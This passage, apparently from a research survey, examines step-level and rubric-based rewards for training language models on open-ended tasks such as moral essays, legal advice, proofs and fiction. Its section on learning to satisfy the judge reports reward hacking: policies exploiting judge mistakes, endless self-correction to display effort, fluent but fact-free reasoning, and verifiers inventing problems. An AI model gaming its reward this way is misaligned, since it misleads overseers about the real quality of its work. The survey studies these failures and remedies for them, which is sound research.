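There appears to be no published PRM trained on moral reasoning and no published test of a mathematics-trained verifier on it, though either would be easy to miss. The closest work, *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used *MoReBench*'s rubrics as training rewards but gave each response a single score.

The expert essays from *MoReBench* would suit a first test. Researchers could give them, without the rubrics, to a mathematics PRM and to its base model. If what the PRM learned from mathematical step labels applies to reasoning in general, the PRM should rank the high-quality essays above the others more reliably than the base model does. It should also score the two high-quality essays on each dilemma about equally, although they reach opposite conclusions.

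Telling the low-quality essays from the high-quality ones would be too easy, because the experts wrote the low-quality ones in the style of an average middle-school student. A harder test would change one step in a high-quality essay, so that it contradicted an earlier step or treated a mild symptom as proof of a fatal illness. The verifier would have to find the fault in an otherwise good essay. These faults don't depend on a moral theory, so experts who disagree about the climb could still agree on the labels.

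## Can step-level rewards work where there is no answer key?

A rubric can replace the answer key in training as well as in testing. Experts or a language model write the criteria, a judge model scores each step against them, and the model being trained learns from the scores. In one comparison on research reports, adding step scores of this kind improved results by 3.5 points over rewarding only the finished report. There is much less evidence for essays, advice or moral questions, and in any subject the model may learn to get higher scores without reasoning better.

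### One round of training

Suppose the lender in the loan example learns that it still has time to sue, and asks whether it should. Training on this question could adapt a method that Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) developed for mathematics in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, with a rubric score replacing their answer check. One round could work as follows.

1. A lawyer writes the criteria. Checking whether the borrower could pay earns 0.4, and so does comparing the legal costs with the debt. Assuming that a win in court guarantees payment costs 1.0.
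2. The policy writes four answers in numbered steps.
3. A judge model scores each answer as a whole. It also links each criterion to the step where the answer meets it or should have met it.
4. A program adds up the points for each step and scales them, as GRPO does, against the points for the same step in the other answers.
5. Every word in a step receives the credit for the whole answer plus the credit for that step.
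6. Training updates the policy using these credits.

Here is the result for step 2, if that is where each answer should check the borrower's ability to pay:

| Answer | Overall score | Credit for whole answer | Points for step 2 | Total credit for step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +1.41 | 0.4 | +2.41 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | +1.00 |
| D | 0.4 | −1.41 | 0 | −2.41 |

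The policy would learn nothing from B and C without step scores, but with them it learns to prefer C's second step to B's. However, matching steps by number works only if the answers follow a similar order, and one lawyer's second step may be about costs while another's is about evidence. Grouping similar steps, as Zhang and colleagues did in medicine, reduces this problem.

### Rewarding only the final response

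Step scores have to improve on the simpler method of having the judge give each response a single rubric score. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this simpler way and tested it on 1,000 health conversations from HealthBench, which has criteria written by physicians.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating, without a rubric | 23.9% |
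| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A policy trained with a rubric written without a reference answer scored 8.1 points higher than one trained on the judge's overall ratings, so a policy can learn a good deal without an answer key. Adding the reference answer raised the score by another 3.9 points. Reference answers also helped language models find errors in commonsense reasoning.

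Some of these rubrics contain an answer key. In one example about a patient with severe acidosis, one criterion requires the response to recommend about 150 milliequivalents of bicarbonate, the dose in the reference answer, and another requires the right formula. The rubric therefore covers a reasoning step, but the credit for that step is spread over the whole response.

### What step scores add

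In *Dr.Credit*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model to research open-ended questions on the web and write a report. They used the same rubric to score the report and each step, meaning each search or page visit. After a visit, a judge compares the page with the evidence already collected for each criterion and gives credit only for new support. A search earns credit if it leads to a useful page or if its results contain useful evidence.

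| Test | Reward for the report only | With step credit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRubric (similar to the training questions) | 67.4 | 70.6 |
| ResearchQA (scholarly questions) | 75.4 | 79.8 |
| DeepResearchBench (long reports) | 43.2 | 46.1 |
| ResearchRubrics (criteria written by experts) | 46.8 | 50.3 |
| Average | 58.2 | 61.7 |

The gain was about as large on the three unfamiliar tests as on the familiar one. Breaking ties could explain the gain in Gwak and Ritter's experiment but probably not this one, because rubric scores for reports already fall on a graded scale and seldom tie.

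However, the steps that earn their own credit gather evidence, and whether a web page supports a criterion is fairly easy to check. The final step, in which the model weighs the evidence and writes the report, receives only the credit for the whole report. The experiment supports using step-level rewards for gathering evidence in open-ended tasks, but doesn't test them on judgment.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, reward the reasoning, though they score the whole chain of thought instead of each step. They argue that steps in open-ended tasks often can't be judged separately. GPT-4o compares a preferred answer with a rejected one and lists about five things that the better answer took into account. During training, another model rates how well the chain of thought covers each item, from 2 to 10, where 6 means adequate. The average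 rating $\bar{s}$ becomes a checklist reward:

$$r_{\text{chk}} = \max\left(0, \frac{\bar{s} - 6}{4}\right).$$

Good reasoning and good answers tend to go together, so adding this reward directly would partly pay for the same thing twice. Liu and colleagues subtract the amount they would expect from the answer's own score, $r_{\text{out}}$, and keep what is left:

$$\text{bonus} = 0.05 \times \max\left(0,\; r_{\text{chk}} - \alpha\, r_{\text{out}}\right),$$

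where $\alpha$ is a running average of the ratio between the two rewards. Suppose two answers both score 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.4, and their chains of thought average 8 and 6 on the checklist. The first earns a bonus of 0.015 and the second earns none. This is small, but it can decide which answer the policy learns from when the answers' own scores are close.

The researchers trained five small models with and without the bonus and had GPT-4.1 compare the two versions' answers to 480 questions. The versions trained with the bonus won more often than they lost, by 7.7 to 10.9 percentage points. The model with the largest gain won about 45% of comparisons and lost 34%. The 95% intervals for two of the five models included zero. On AlpacaEval 2.0, another set of open-ended questions, the bonus raised win rates adjusted for answer length by only 0.02 to 2 points.

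The subtraction seems to matter a great deal. For two of the models, the full method beat a version without the subtraction by almost as much as it beat training with no checklist, so the plain checklist score may have added very little for those two.

One of the paper's examples also casts doubt on whether the reasoning improved. When the model trained with the bonus was asked about the main challenges in education, its chain of thought was a list of intentions: identify categories, give examples, consider the effects on different groups and "ensure the answer is comprehensive". The answer was more detailed, but the chain of thought contained no reasoning about education. Kierans and colleagues made a similar complaint about moral rubrics.

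### Scoring the parts of an argument

Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, score individual sentences by their role in an argument. They use a scheme by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose parts include claims, data (the facts behind a claim) and warrants (the reasons why the facts support it). In the loan example, "the borrower paid £500 in May 2020" is data, "a part payment restarts the clock" is a warrant and "the lender can still sue" is a claim. A small classifier labels each sentence, and the score is

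$$\text{TRACE} = 0.7\,V + 0.3\,C.$$

$V$ measures how closely each sentence's labels match a list of approved combinations. $C$ measures whether the sentences are in a good order. A warrant followed by a claim raises $C$, and two expressions of uncertainty in a row lower it.

Kim and Yang trained a 1.5B model on grade-school mathematics with rewards for correct answers and length. Adding TRACE to those rewards raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.7%, and on school science questions from 57.9% to 59.9%. This is a substantial gain from a reward that doesn't check whether any sentence is true. But the training still used an answer key. The researchers also relied on answer keys to design the score, choosing which transitions counted as good or bad partly by how well they predicted accuracy on other tests. On creative writing, TRACE matched GPT-4.1's preference between two responses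 exactly half the time, no better than chance.

The approved combinations would also work badly for legal advice. A sentence labelled only as a claim, such as "the lender can still sue", gets full marks for $V$. "The lender can probably still sue, unless the £500 was for another debt" contains a claim, a qualifier and a rebuttal, so it would get only a third of the marks. A careful lawyer would usually prefer the second sentence.

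### Grading proofs, and grading the grader

Mathematical proofs written in ordinary prose are a middle case, with checkable steps but no answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write such proofs, using another model's grades as the reward.

Mathematicians graded a sample of model-written proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. The researchers then trained a verifier to list each proof's problems and predict its grade. The verifier isn't a PRM because it gives one grade per proof, but it must identify specific faults.

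A verifier could still earn the full reward by correctly giving a flawed proof 0, even if the flaw it reported did not exist. So mathematicians also graded the verifier's reports, and the researchers used those grades to train a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the proof's score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score removed most of the incentive to invent problems.

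The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work. Its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}},$$

where $R_{\text{self}}$ is high if its self-assessment matches the verifier's grade and describes real problems. If a proof deserves 0, admitting this accurately can earn 0.24, while claiming that the proof is perfect earns nothing.

As the proofs improved, the researchers automated the labelling. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every problem the verifier reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest grade, the proof received that grade. If it confirmed none of the reports, the proof received a 1. Unclear cases went to experts or were dropped. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labels entirely.

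Experts marked the final results. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

Several features of mathematics help keep this loop reliable. It starts from expert grades, and experts can check its output. Confirming an alleged error is easier than finding one. Repeated checking is also valuable because a single serious error invalidates a proof. If one reading has a 10% chance of catching a subtle error, 64 independent readings have a 99.9% chance ($1 - 0.9^{64}$) of catching it at least once. They could still all miss an error that the model can't recognise.

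Essays and advice lack some of these features. If a verifier read an essay about the Himalayan expedition 64 times, it would almost certainly raise an objection, such as that the essay gives too little weight to the medical research. To decide whether the objection is sound, the meta-verifier would have to settle the original dispute. Because the labelling rule uses the lowest grade that holds up, it would tend to mark down any essay that takes a clear position. A meta-verifier could still check factual objections, such as that the essay ignores Alex's symptoms.

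No one appears to have published an equivalent of the full loop for essays or advice, but some projects use parts of it. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite a user's question as a search query, an intermediate step in answering it. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into a rubric. Before using a judge with this rubric, they tested whether it ranked the rewrites as the experts had. The test was fairly easy to pass because it used the same rewrites the experts had explained. Combining the rubric with a search-quality score improved retrieval by up to 6% over simple pass-or-fail rewards. But the search-quality score still depended on known answers, and the training questions were general knowledge.

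### Learning to satisfy the judge

DeepSeek's warning that a policy will learn to exploit a PRM applies to rubric judges too. Early in training, higher scores may reflect better work. Later, the policy can run out of easy improvements and start to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, measured this in short fiction. With a fixed rubric, the training reward rose steadily, but the stories' win rate against the original model's stories did not consistently improve. The stories also became more repetitive, and a few contained stray words in other languages. The researchers then trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence or character development. Performance on the chosen criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 training steps and then fell.

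Rewards for reasoning have similar problems. Xie and colleagues found that a mathematics model trained with whole-response rubric scores learned to correct and recheck itself endlessly, because the rubric rewarded visible effort. This happened in 48.1% of its solutions to AIME 2025 problems. In Kim and Yang's preliminary experiments, a model rewarded only for its TRACE score shortened its reasoning to a single claim with minimal evidence and no hedging. When they also rewarded length, it wrote well-structured reasoning that had little to do with the facts.

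Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Crediting each step separately.** Xie and colleagues' method cut endless self-correction from 48.1% to 26.5%. An extra step with no counterpart in the other solutions earns no step credit, so there is less to gain from adding more. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose by 3.57 points over whole-response rubric scores for an 8B model.
- **Keeping a reward for the right answer.** Kim and Yang report that this reduced both kinds of gaming, but they give no rates. *LongTraceRL* (2026) goes further and gives credit for reasoning only when the final answer is correct. Otherwise, a model could earn credit just by listing names from the documents it had read.
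- **Changing the criteria during training.** Motwani and colleagues added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave it half the total weight. Their judge also compared pairs of stories instead of scoring each one separately. The trained model won 73.9% of comparisons with the original model, while one trained on a fixed rubric won 57.5%.

The first two remedies used an answer key in these experiments, so they may work less well without one. In Xie and colleagues' method, for example, the answer check supplies the credit for the whole solution. Changing the criteria doesn't need a key, but Motwani and colleagues tested it only on final responses. They propose extending it to longer tasks by judging the sources first, then the synthesis, then the report.

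### Training and testing with similar judges

If the same judge supplies the reward and the test score, a policy that exploits the judge's mistakes will appear to improve. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for both. If it overrates long answers, for example, the policy would learn to write longer ones and its test score would rise. The physicians' criteria limit the problem, but GPT-4o mini still decides whether an answer meets them. GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, provides some independent evidence. Rubric training on science questions also improved results there, by up to 7% compared with training on the judge's overall ratings.

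Using a second model as the judge helps only if its mistakes differ from the first model's. Liu and colleagues used a Qwen model to score the reasoning and GPT-4.1 to compare the final answers, and a check with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 80 of the questions also favoured their method. But all three models may be biased towards answers that look thorough and have many headings, like the one about education.

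Shao and colleagues offer both weak and strong evidence of this kind. The average quality of their verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the meta-verifier that measured this had also supplied the reward. The contest results are much more convincing because mathematicians marked the proofs.

Human labels can also keep a general-purpose judge accurate. In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that can apply any written rubric. DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations and scores for 20,000 examples, and the researchers kept the roughly 14,000 whose scores matched known labels. This filter would still accept a correct score with a bad explanation, the loophole the meta-verifier was meant to close.

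Motwani and colleagues took more care than most to avoid circular testing. They used a frozen copy of the original model as the judge in training and three other models to judge the results on one of the writing tests. The trained model's stories beat the original's in 69% of comparisons judged by GPT-5.2, 65% of those judged by DeepSeek V3.2 and 59% of those judged by Claude 4.5 Opus. But when Claude scored the stories against a rubric instead, the trained model scored slightly lower than the original, at 40.0 against 40.8.

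Three professional annotators also compared 500 pairs of stories each and preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. This is good evidence that training with a model judge can produce writing that people like better. But they compared the trained model only with the original, so the evidence that changing the criteria works better than a fixed rubric still comes from model judges.
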